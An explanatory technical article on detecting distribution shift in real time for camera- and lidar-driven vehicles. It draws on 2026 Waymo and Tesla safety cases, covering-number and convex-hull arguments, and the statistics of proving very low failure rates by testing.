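# Real-time alarms for distribution shift in high-dimensional sensor inputs, and why the input space cannot be sampled exhaustively

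## Inputs that leave the training distribution while a system is running

Distribution-shift detection means noticing, while a machine-learning model is in use, that its inputs no longer resemble its training data. It is important for models that steer vehicles and robots using cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers train such a model on a finite set of recorded frames. When the model receives a different kind of frame, it still returns an output in the usual format, often with the usual confidence, so the output alone doesn't reveal the shift. A real-time detector runs alongside the model, compares each new frame with what it learned from the training data, and raises an alarm if the mismatch is large enough. Statisticians have studied anomalies and outliers for decades, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods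 Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace the version for deep neural networks back only to about 2016.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and went on. The flood swept it away. The Washington Times (2026), which gave the location, reported that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it restricted which inputs the cars would meet, using weather-related operating limits and map changes to keep them off fast roads where flooding was likely. It left changes to how the cars handle such inputs for later, and told TTNews (2026) that it was working on "additional software safeguards".

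Waymo's training data probably held too few floods, though this is an inference because the filing leaves the field for the cause blank. Two months earlier, Waymo (2026) had presented a simulator for generating rare events that are "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", and one of its sample scenes was a suburban cul-de-sac under standing flood water. The fleet had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo would have had less reason to simulate floods if it had recorded plenty of real ones. However, the car detected the water and still did not stop, so the case is less clear-cut than one in which a model fails to detect something new.

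### The training distribution and how it can shift

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the developers drew the model's training inputs. Nobody can write it down for a driving camera, because it depends on the cities where the cars collected data, the hours and seasons, the height of the lens and the engineers' choices about which recordings to keep. Anyone working with it has only a finite sample. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume that this sample is incomplete and may include few examples of the situations that matter for safety.

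Distribution shift is a change, after deployment, in the distribution that produces the inputs or their correct outputs. For an input x and its correct output y, the joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) gives how often each input occurs and p(y | x) gives which output is correct for it.

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Fog alters the image of a pedestrian but not the correct label. Li and colleagues give image noise and the move from handwritten to typed characters as examples.

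Semantic shift brings in classes that were absent from training, so that no label available to the model is correct. Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. Researchers divide these cases further into near OOD, where the new class resembles the old ones, and far OOD, where it does not. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.)

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), which means that the correct output for the same input changes. For example, if a city lowers its default speed limit without putting up new signs, a car's camera frames can look the same as before even though the correct speed is now lower. A detector that sees only the inputs cannot catch a pure concept shift, because nothing it measures has changed.

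Whether an event is a covariate shift or a semantic shift depends on the model as well as on the world. A flooded road is a covariate shift for a network that marks each patch of ground as drivable or not, because the correct answer, "not drivable", is one of its outputs. The same flood is a semantic shift for a network that classifies objects from a fixed list that lacks deep water.

### Rare inputs, OOD inputs and changed streams

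An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one produced by a distribution other than the training distribution. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) use essentially this definition in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, and acknowledge that machine-learning researchers have never defined the term precisely. This is difficult partly because the definition depends on where an input came from, and a detector has only the input. Two distributions can overlap, so the same frame of wet asphalt might have come from either. An OOD input is also not necessarily dangerous. The same researchers found that a controller often kept a simulated pole balanced under physics it had not been trained on.

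A rare input does not show that the distribution has shifted, because the training distribution itself occasionally produces odd inputs. Data collected in a desert for long enough might include a tumbleweed the size of a car, for example. Li and colleagues describe such inputs as belonging to low-density regions of the training distribution. A detector cannot tell with any certainty from a single strange frame whether the input is rare or out of distribution (OOD). Cai and Koutsoukos list three explanations for such a frame: it may be a rare example from the training distribution, it may be OOD, or the training examples may not have been independent draws from one distribution. The last explanation is plausible for video, where each frame is nearly a copy of the one before.

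A stream of inputs can also undergo a lasting change without containing a single novel input. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, which its cars treat as four-way stops, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes ask a human to confirm before they proceed. These requests arrived all at once and formed a backlog, some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed, and the company suspended service in the area. The confirmation system broke because its capacity suited the lower proportion of dark signals before the outage.

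A detector that checks only whether each frame is unusual could have missed that change altogether. It is also easy to mistake a rare event for a lasting change. A car that films at 20 frames a second and spends ten seconds behind a truck piled with furniture collects 200 unusual frames in a row, all of which may come from one rare event. The designer has to decide how long a change must persist before it counts as lasting, and that decision ought to depend on what the car would do differently.

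### What a monitor can watch

An alarm based on the model's error compares each output with the right answer and sounds when the gap grows. This works during development because people have labelled the test frames, but nobody labels the live frames on the road. Some right answers become available later, as when the car gets close enough to an obstacle to measure properly the distance it had estimated from afar, but by then it has already acted on the estimate. Investigations supply others, but most probably never become known, because a perception error usually has no consequences that anyone notices.

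Even labels that come from crashes can arrive late and be incomplete. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras, and Tesla added a "degradation detection system" that is meant to warn the driver when the view gets too poor. The US regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating whether it does. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) includes a fatal crash of 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report of that crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla also described limits in its internal data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. If a manufacturer has trouble counting crashes, it cannot keep a running count of the frames its system misjudges.

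Neither the error rate from design-time testing nor the model's own confidence is safe to rely on when inputs leave the training distribution. The error rate describes data like the training data, and Cai and Koutsoukos warn that the true rate may differ once out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs arrive. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may also be quite confident in the label it gives an airplane.

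That leaves the inputs, which are available at once and in full. A monitor built on them has five parts: a sensor frame, a score, a decision rule, an alarm and a response. The sensor frame, for instance one camera image, goes to the driving model and the monitor at the same time. The monitor reduces the frame to a score, a single number that is higher the less the frame resembles the training data. The simplest decision rule is a threshold, which is met when one score exceeds a fixed level. An accumulator instead gathers evidence over many frames, so it can respond to a long run of mildly unusual ones. When the rule's condition is met, the monitor raises an alarm. The response Cai and Koutsoukos have in mind is a switch to a different controller or to human supervision, and a car might also slow down or pull over.

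They require two things of this chain. It has to run with about as much time and memory as the driving model itself needs, and they report roughly meeting this standard for speed in a simulated emergency-braking system. It also has to avoid excessive false alarms. They warn that judging each frame separately can produce so many that they interfere with the system the monitor is meant to protect.

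Any part can fail while the others work. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that the later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA has since asked Tesla how long the system takes from when an obscurity comes into view to recognising it, from recognition to deciding whether to stay engaged, from first detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asked which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

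NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries by Waymo cars into freeway construction zones. In six of them, in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. In the other seven, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the May entries to software that had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A better detector would not help with the priority error, which can occur even when a car has recognised the zone.

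A software update in June addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. There were still eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles and, with no final fix ready, kept them off all freeways. The engineers in this case knew which kind of scene the software had to detect, whereas a general detector has to catch kinds that nobody has listed.

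### A running example

The numerical examples from here on use the same imaginary car. It travels at 27 m/s (about 97 km/h or 60 mph) and has a single forward camera that delivers 20 frames a second. Its designers will tolerate one false alarm per 100 hours of driving.

A hundred hours of driving is 7.2 million frames and about 9,700 km. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary frame in a thousand would seem accurate on a test set, but in this car it would raise a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Rare inputs can also cause too many false alarms. Something that appears in one training frame per million will appear in about seven frames per 100 hours even if the distribution hasn't shifted, and an alarm for each of them would be about seven times as many as the tolerance allows.

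The same tolerance seems to allow too many false alarms for a fleet. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove ten hours a day under this rule, the company would face about 450 false alarms daily, and if every alarm required human confirmation, it would need staff to handle them. The San Francisco backlog came from confirmation requests like these.

However, the car moves 1.35 m per frame while the detector waits. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA counts a crash as relevant if the system was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began, which in the example is 300 frames and 405 m of road. If the detector collects evidence for a full second before it decides, 20 of those frames have passed and the car has travelled 27 m without beginning to brake.

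## Why the input space cannot be covered by samples

Engineers need an alarm largely because they cannot test the driving model beforehand on every input it might meet. The first reason they cannot is the number of possible inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each number can take 256 values, so there are 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7398. CIFAR, a research collection of images this size, has 50,000 training images. Frames from a driving camera are much larger, and at one megapixel the number of possible frames has about 7.2 million digits.

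A tester would need to try far fewer images than the total number possible. Almost all possible images look like television static, which a camera will never record on a road. Many of the others are near-duplicates, since changing one pixel of a truck by one brightness level leaves a picture of the same truck. A tester could skip the static and try one image from each group of near-duplicates, so the number of tests needed depends on how many groups there are.

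### Covering the space with examples

A covering number is the smallest number of examples that leaves every point of a space within some chosen distance of an example. To find a lower limit for it, suppose that each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, so that the possible inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Measure the distance between two inputs by the coordinate in which they differ most. The inputs within distance ε of an example then form a smaller cube with sides of length 2ε and volume (2ε)^d. N examples cover a volume of at most N × (2ε)^d, and together they have to cover the whole cube, which has volume 1. Therefore

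N ≥ (1/(2ε))^d.

A tolerance of ε = 0.25 is very loose, because it treats two pixels as alike when they differ by a quarter of the range from black to white. Covering all possible inputs for the small image, which has 3,072 numbers, still requires at least 2^3072 examples, or about 10^925.

A road scene can be described with far fewer numbers than its pixels, though. An engineer might use 20 parameters, such as the height of the sun, the density of the fog, the wetness of the road, the dirt on the lens and the distance to the next vehicle. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives ten settings for each parameter and 10^20 combinations. At 20 frames a second, the car in the running example would need about 160 billion years to record one frame of each combination, which is more than ten times the age of the universe. Waymo's 4,488 recalled cars, recording at the same rate around the clock, would need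 about 35 million years. A simulator that produced a million frames a second would need about three million years.

Even a complete set of 10^20 tests would support a conclusion about untested scenes only if the model behaved the same way throughout each small cube. That assumption may not hold, because a network can give the right answer at the tested point and a wrong one nearby.

Software testers can use far fewer tests than there are combinations of settings by choosing them so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Twenty parameters with ten settings each have 19,000 such pairs, and each test contains 190 of them, so fewer than a thousand well-chosen tests are enough. These tests would catch a failure that needs only a low sun and a wet road, but they could easily miss one that also needs a white trailer across the lane. Nobody knows in advance how many conditions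 a failure takes, and no scheme of this kind can vary a parameter that the engineer left off the list.

### Whether new inputs lie between old ones

Even if samples cannot cover the input space, new inputs might still lie between old ones. The convex hull of a set of points defines "between" precisely. It contains every weighted average of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the input lies in the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it lies outside.

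"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" quotes a theorem, credited there to Bárány and Füredi, about N samples drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As stated there, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of the samples goes to 0 as d grows if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if N is above it. This threshold is about 10^13 samples at d = 100 and about 10^459 at the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image.

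The part of the statement about small N is correct, but the part about large N cannot be, and the mistake makes the problem look easier than it is. Suppose that x lies in the hull of samples p₁, …, p_N from a ball of radius 1 centred on zero. Since x is a weighted average of the samples, |x|² = x · x is the same weighted average of the products x · pᵢ, so x · pᵢ ≥ |x|² for at least one sample. This means x lies inside the ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to pᵢ. That ball has a radius of at most 1/2, so it fills at most 1/2^d of the original. The N balls formed this way, one for each sample, together contain the hull, so a new point lands in the hull with a probability of at most N/2^d.

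With 10^13 samples in 100 dimensions, that probability is at most about 10^-17. An even chance takes at least 2^99 samples, or about 6 × 10^29. Below the lower threshold, however, every training point is probably a corner of the hull. By the same bound, the expected number of training points that lie inside the hull of the others is at most N²/2^d, which equals 1/d² at the threshold.

Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples*, calculated how many samples are enough for the hull to contain nearly every new point. The answer depends on how often the distribution produces extreme values. For distributions that produce them often, a number that grows exponentially with d is enough. For the Gaussian distribution, the sufficient number grows faster than any exponential c^d but slower than exp(d²). For the uniform ball, it grows like exp(c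 · d² · log d), with c a constant. Fewer samples may be enough in each case, but for the ball at least, the bound of 2^d already puts the required number out of reach.

The number of samples needed to cover a space grows noticeably even in a few dimensions. A blog post repeats the simulations from the paper *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* under the same title. It reports that, for Gaussian data, a new point has a roughly even chance of falling in the convex hull of ten samples in two dimensions, and that the same chance requires about 250 samples in seven dimensions.

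Real images might be more orderly than random points, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested image collections. They passed the images through ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers it uses to label the image. The researchers randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images.

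| Collection | Training images | Inside hull, 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small colour images) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 of the 512 numbers, almost every test photograph already counts as extrapolation, even though the test and training photographs come from the same collection. The share that counts as interpolation declines in the same way for raw pixels.

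These results also count against part of the coverage argument. Networks of this kind label most test photographs correctly, so they evidently don't need to have seen examples on all sides of an input. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that a model isn't more likely to do badly on an input because it lies outside the hull, so that alone is no reason to doubt a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

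For the same reason, an alarm that sounds whenever a frame falls outside the hull is useless. If the driving camera's frames behaved like the ImageNet photographs, a hull test on 30 numbers would flag 99% of ordinary frames, giving the car in the running example nearly 20 false alarms every second.

Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, see somewhat more value in the hull. They compared 109 classification data sets and found surprisingly weak links between the number of dimensions and how well models handled new data. They still expect predictions to be less reliable outside the hull in most practical cases, but they note that an input just outside it, close to some training examples, can be easier than one inside it where examples are sparse. They also warn that the test stops being useful when there are more dimensions than samples, since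 almost every new point then falls outside the hull. Their data sets had between 2 and 3,758 features, so it isn't clear how much of this applies to a camera with millions of pixel values.

### Data that occupy only part of the space

The best reply to the covering argument is that real data don't fill the cube. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of variables needed to describe where a point lies within it. A curve that winds through a 100-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number gives the position along it. Camera frames probably have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than pixels. When the car moves forward a metre, millions of pixel values change together because of a change in one variable, the car's position.

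Low intrinsic dimension does little to reduce the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the samples' convex hull. Balestriero and colleagues drew samples from a winding curve and found that this number still grew exponentially with the dimensions the curve wound through. It stopped growing only when the data lay in a flat subspace. When they kept Gaussian samples in a flat four-dimensional subspace and added dimensions around it, the number of samples needed did not change.

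Covering the inputs takes far fewer examples if they lie on a low-dimensional surface. On a curve of length 50, 500 evenly spaced examples are enough to put every point within 0.05 of one, however many dimensions surround the curve. For a surface of intrinsic dimension k, the number of examples needed to put every point within ε of one grows roughly as (1/(2ε))^k, so the exponent is k rather than the full input dimension d. A high pixel count therefore doesn't show that testing is hopeless.

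But testing becomes practical only when the exponent is much smaller. The list of 20 scene parameters already accounts for this objection, because it replaces millions of pixel values with 20 underlying quantities, and it still leads to 10^20 cases. With k = 6 there would be only a million cases, which a team could run in a day, but a city street almost certainly has more than six things that can vary.

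The other difficulty is that a shift may take the input off the surface. Suppose a stone chips the camera's lens. Every frame now contains a smear that no training frame had, and no point on the old surface includes it. Even a set of examples that covered the old surface perfectly would give a tester no information about how the model behaves on the smeared frames.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues make a related argument about generating test inputs in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025). Testers of ordinary software can generate many random inputs because they know which inputs the program accepts. To do the same for a neural network, they would need an accurate model of the surface on which realistic inputs lie. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues consider building such a model as hard as training a network that generalises perfectly. They don't prove this, and it looks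 too strong, since a generator with some gaps can still produce useful tests. But a tester could not show that the generator had no gaps, so the original coverage problem would remain.

### Restricting where the system operates

Developers can also make the input space smaller by narrowing an automated system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend it to work. These conditions can include certain roads, speeds, hours and kinds of weather. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo narrowed this domain by keeping its cars off fast roads where flooding was likely.

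If a developer halves the range of each of the 20 scene parameters and keeps the same spacing between tests, each parameter has five settings instead of ten. The number of combinations drops from 10^20 to 5^20, or about 10^14. No plausible increase in testing could match this millionfold reduction. The 4,488 cars could then record every combination in about 34 years if each frame showed a new one. In reality it would take far longer, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and common scenes recur.

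A restriction of this kind applies only to conditions that someone has named. Limiting a car to dry freeways in daylight rules out snow and darkness, but the car could still encounter any object that might fall off a truck.

The system also has to know when it has left the permitted conditions. A clock, a map or a weather forecast can be enough to check some conditions before the car sets out, but only the car's own sensors can detect others, such as the construction zones that led to California's freeway ban. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo had paused its freeway service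 in May over similar incidents and gradually resumed it from late July.

A freeway can be inside the domain in the afternoon and have a closure by night. If the cars can't reliably recognise closures, a rule that excludes them is of little use, and the operator has to exclude a broader condition that it can check, as Waymo did with freeways. Waymo still provides more than half a million driverless rides a week on surface streets. California will lift its restrictions once the company shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The operational design domain thus reduces what a detector has to do, but a person or a system still has to detect when a car reaches the edge of the domain.

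### Random testing and very rare failures

A tester can also estimate how often the system fails without covering the space, by drawing inputs at random from the conditions of use and counting the failures. If the system fails on a random input with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. After that many tests without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p.

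This calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions. Three thousand random tests without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, whether each input consists of two numbers or three million. For the same reason, a pollster needs no larger a random sample for a large country than for a small one. The covering argument therefore does not apply to random testing, where the number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures have to be.

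For the most critical software, that cost is prohibitive. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked through the numbers at NASA's Langley Research Center. They took as their target a probability of failure of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. If the failure probability per input stays constant, the time to the first failure follows an exponential distribution, and the mean time to failure is

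10 hours / (−ln(1 − 10^-9)) ≈ 10^10 hours.

A tester running one copy of the system should expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait is still 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate precisely. For a system that processes ten inputs a second, the target allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10^-15 per input.

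Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended the trend to the target and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program to find.

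Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less.

Testers could also try to establish a very low failure rate by measuring two higher rates separately and multiplying them. If a driving model fails on one input in 10,000 and an independent monitor misses one in 10,000 of those failures, both fail on only one input in 100 million. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the experimenters ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on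 the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. A driving model and a monitor trained on the same frames would probably also tend to fail on the same inputs, since any kind of scene missing from those frames is missing for both.

Random testing is practical for less extreme targets. To show with 99% confidence that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, testers need about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure. According to Littlewood, engineers carried out such a test on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

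### How many miles are enough

Road vehicles fall between these two cases. Human drivers have many crashes in total, but fatal ones are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

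The lowest estimate assumes that the cars have no failures. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the number of miles required is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). For deaths at 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. The other estimates allow for some failures and are much higher.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
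|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance in their first estimate for deaths and about 500 years to cover the distance in the last. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

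Waymo's latest published total is 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 200 times Google's earlier mileage. It exceeds all three estimates for injuries and is slightly below the lowest one for deaths. The company counts 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than a benchmark for human drivers on the same kinds of surface street. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) summarises an independent study of roughly 50 million of Waymo's miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. For injuries, developers can now do much of what Kalra and Paddock thought impractical.

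The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and its percentages imply about three such crashes where the human benchmark predicts 58. That large difference doesn't establish a death rate. Under Kalra and Paddock's assumptions about speed and hours, a fleet of 4,488 cars would still take more than eleven years to drive 11 billion miles. Fewer miles would be needed if the cars were much more than 20% safer than people.

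Critics of the RAND method object that it treats the car as if nobody knew anything about it before it drove. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that one should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had from their precautions and earlier tests. The author considers this more realistic but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the result depends heavily on that initial confidence, and developers who start with little gain little from the driving. In a simple Bayesian calculation by Littlewood, a system that has run for some number of hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for the same number again.

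Adding up the miles is also a problem in itself. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. For safety-critical software, Littlewood suggests the cautious rule of treating a program as new after every fix, because any fix can introduce a fault. Under that rule, Waymo's construction-zone update of June 2026 would have reset its mileage count to zero. That rule is probably too strict for a car, since most of what the old software did well presumably survived the update, but nobody can reliably say how much.

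### Conditions missing from the tests

Even unlimited random testing would estimate the failure rate only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. Let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds, and let P(x) be the probability of drawing x during testing. Random tests estimate the sum of P(x) · f(x) over all inputs. After a shift, the inputs follow another distribution Q, and the failure rate becomes the sum of Q(x) · f(x). The model still fails on the same inputs, but the probabilities of those inputs have changed.

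Suppose the model always fails in one condition, which accounts for one frame in a billion where the tests take place. This adds 10^-9 to the measured failure rate, and a tester would need to examine about three billion random frames for a 95% chance of seeing the condition at least once. If the cars then move to a city where the condition accounts for one frame in a hundred, the same failures add 10^-2, ten million times as much.

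Test results carry over to new conditions when the change is limited. If no input becomes more than M times as common as it was, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of M. But the tester has to know M to use this guarantee. And if the new conditions include an input that never occurred in the old ones, there is no such M, however many tests the model has passed.

The 271.3 million miles in Waymo's comparison come from cities without appreciable snowfall, so they provide almost no evidence about driving in snow, and another billion miles in the same cities would not change that. The human benchmarks also exclude freeways, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes was no evidence that the cars could handle a freeway construction zone. The fleet's failures on Route 101 are therefore consistent with its good record on city streets.

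Littlewood wrote in 2000 that testers could not measure a program's reliability in one environment and use the result to predict its reliability in another. Even in the right environment, tests may include kinds of input in different proportions than real use does. Engineers tested the Sizewell B software intensively during its original assessment, but the tests were not a representative sample of the demands the reactor would make, so the assessors could not derive a failure rate directly from them. They judged that all the evidence together supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 that the plant had originally required.

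Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues conclude that engineers should also check the system while it runs, since the live inputs come from the distribution that matters. The check also needs testing, and random tests can measure how often it raises false alarms but not how many shifts it misses. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, about 300 hours of ordinary driving without an alarm would show with 95% confidence that the detector in the running example meets its limit of one false alarm per 100 hours. Measuring missed shifts would require a random sample of the shifts the car will encounter, which nobody can collect in advance.

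## Whether a detector can be learned from training data alone

If a designer knew both distributions exactly, the best detector would follow from a simple formula. Let p(x) be the probability density of input x under the training distribution and q(x) its density after the shift. The ideal score is the likelihood ratio,

q(x) / p(x),

which gives how many times as common the input has become. The detector flags an input when the ratio exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets to get a tolerable false-alarm rate. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches a larger share of the OOD inputs. If glare fills 1% of training frames and 30% of frames after the shift, a frame with glare has a ratio of 30 and a frame without it has a ratio of about 0.7.

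Training data provide an estimate of p but none of q. A common substitute is to flag inputs with a low p(x), which amounts to treating q as constant. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) objects that densities depend on how engineers encode the input. Suppose the brightness b of training frames is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. If the engineers store b² instead, the density becomes 1/(2b), and the brightest frames now look ten times rarer than frames with brightness 0.1. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of encoding multiplies p and q by the same factor.

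*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) also proves that every score, even one built on exact knowledge of p, does no better than chance against some shifts. A score reduces a whole frame to one number, so many different frames share the same score. Suppose a score ignores whether a lorry approaches from the left or the right, and the training data contain both equally often. If all lorries come from the left after a shift, the scores follow the same distribution as before, and at any threshold the detector flags new frames exactly as often as ordinary ones. Collecting the scores of many independent frames would not help.

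A shift like that may be harmless, since the model has trained on plenty of lorries from the left. The proof rules out a detector that works against every shift, but it does not rule out one that works against the shifts a designer cares about. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify those shifts.

### Inputs that either distribution could produce

Suppose that 90% of a car's training frames show dry road and 10% show wet road, while in a new city 40% show dry road and 60% show wet road. Treat all frames of each kind as identical. If a test contains equally many frames from the two distributions, the best rule is to flag every wet frame as coming from the new city. This rule misclassifies 10% of the training frames and 40% of the new ones, or 25% overall, and more data could not reduce that error.

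If only 5% of the frames come from the new city, a wet frame is about three times as likely to come from the training distribution as from the new city, so the best rule is never to flag anything. The best decision about the same wet frame therefore differs between the two tests.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give the general formula. If a share α of the inputs is OOD, the lowest possible error is the sum (or integral) over all inputs of

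min{(1 − α) · p(x), α · q(x)}.

The lowest error a detector can reach is zero only if the training and shifted distributions don't overlap. Zhang and colleagues think the usual image benchmarks have no overlap, because nobody would expect even a very large collection of animal and vehicle photographs to contain a house number. Overlap seems much more likely for a driving camera, because most training sets contain some rain and some dirt on the lens, and a shift often just makes them more common.

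Some of this error may not matter. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a classifier usually gives identical inputs the same output, wherever they came from. If the driving model handles wet roads well, the city a wet frame came from does not affect how well the car drives.

### What it means to learn a detector

Computer scientists call a task learnable in the probably-approximately-correct (PAC) sense if enough examples will probably yield a rule that is approximately as good as the best one available. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, apply this idea to detectors, extending a conference paper of 2022. The designer first states which pairs of distributions are possible, each consisting of a training distribution and an OOD distribution. The learning algorithm receives n examples from the training distribution of one pair and none from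 its OOD partner. It then outputs a rule that accepts or flags each input, with an error of

(1 − α) · (false-alarm rate) + α · (miss rate).

Detection is learnable if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, enough training examples will produce a detector whose error is within ε of the best available rule's, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ, but the same number must be enough for every candidate pair of training and shifted distributions.

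Learning from examples of only one kind was a known problem long before deep learning. Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning in 1984, discussed learning to recognise elephants without describing everything that isn't an elephant. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) reviews proofs from 1987 onwards that almost no interesting class of rules is learnable from positive examples alone, not even the rules that divide a plane with a straight line.

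Fang and colleagues found a condition that any learnable case must satisfy. Nobody knows α at design time, so one rule has to be nearly the best for every α. This requires that

lowest error = (1 − α) · (lowest false-alarm rate) + α · (lowest miss rate),

where a different rule may achieve each of the three minimums. The wet-road example fails the condition. A rule that never flags anything has no false alarms and a rule that flags everything has no misses, so the right side is zero, while the left side is 25% when α is one half.

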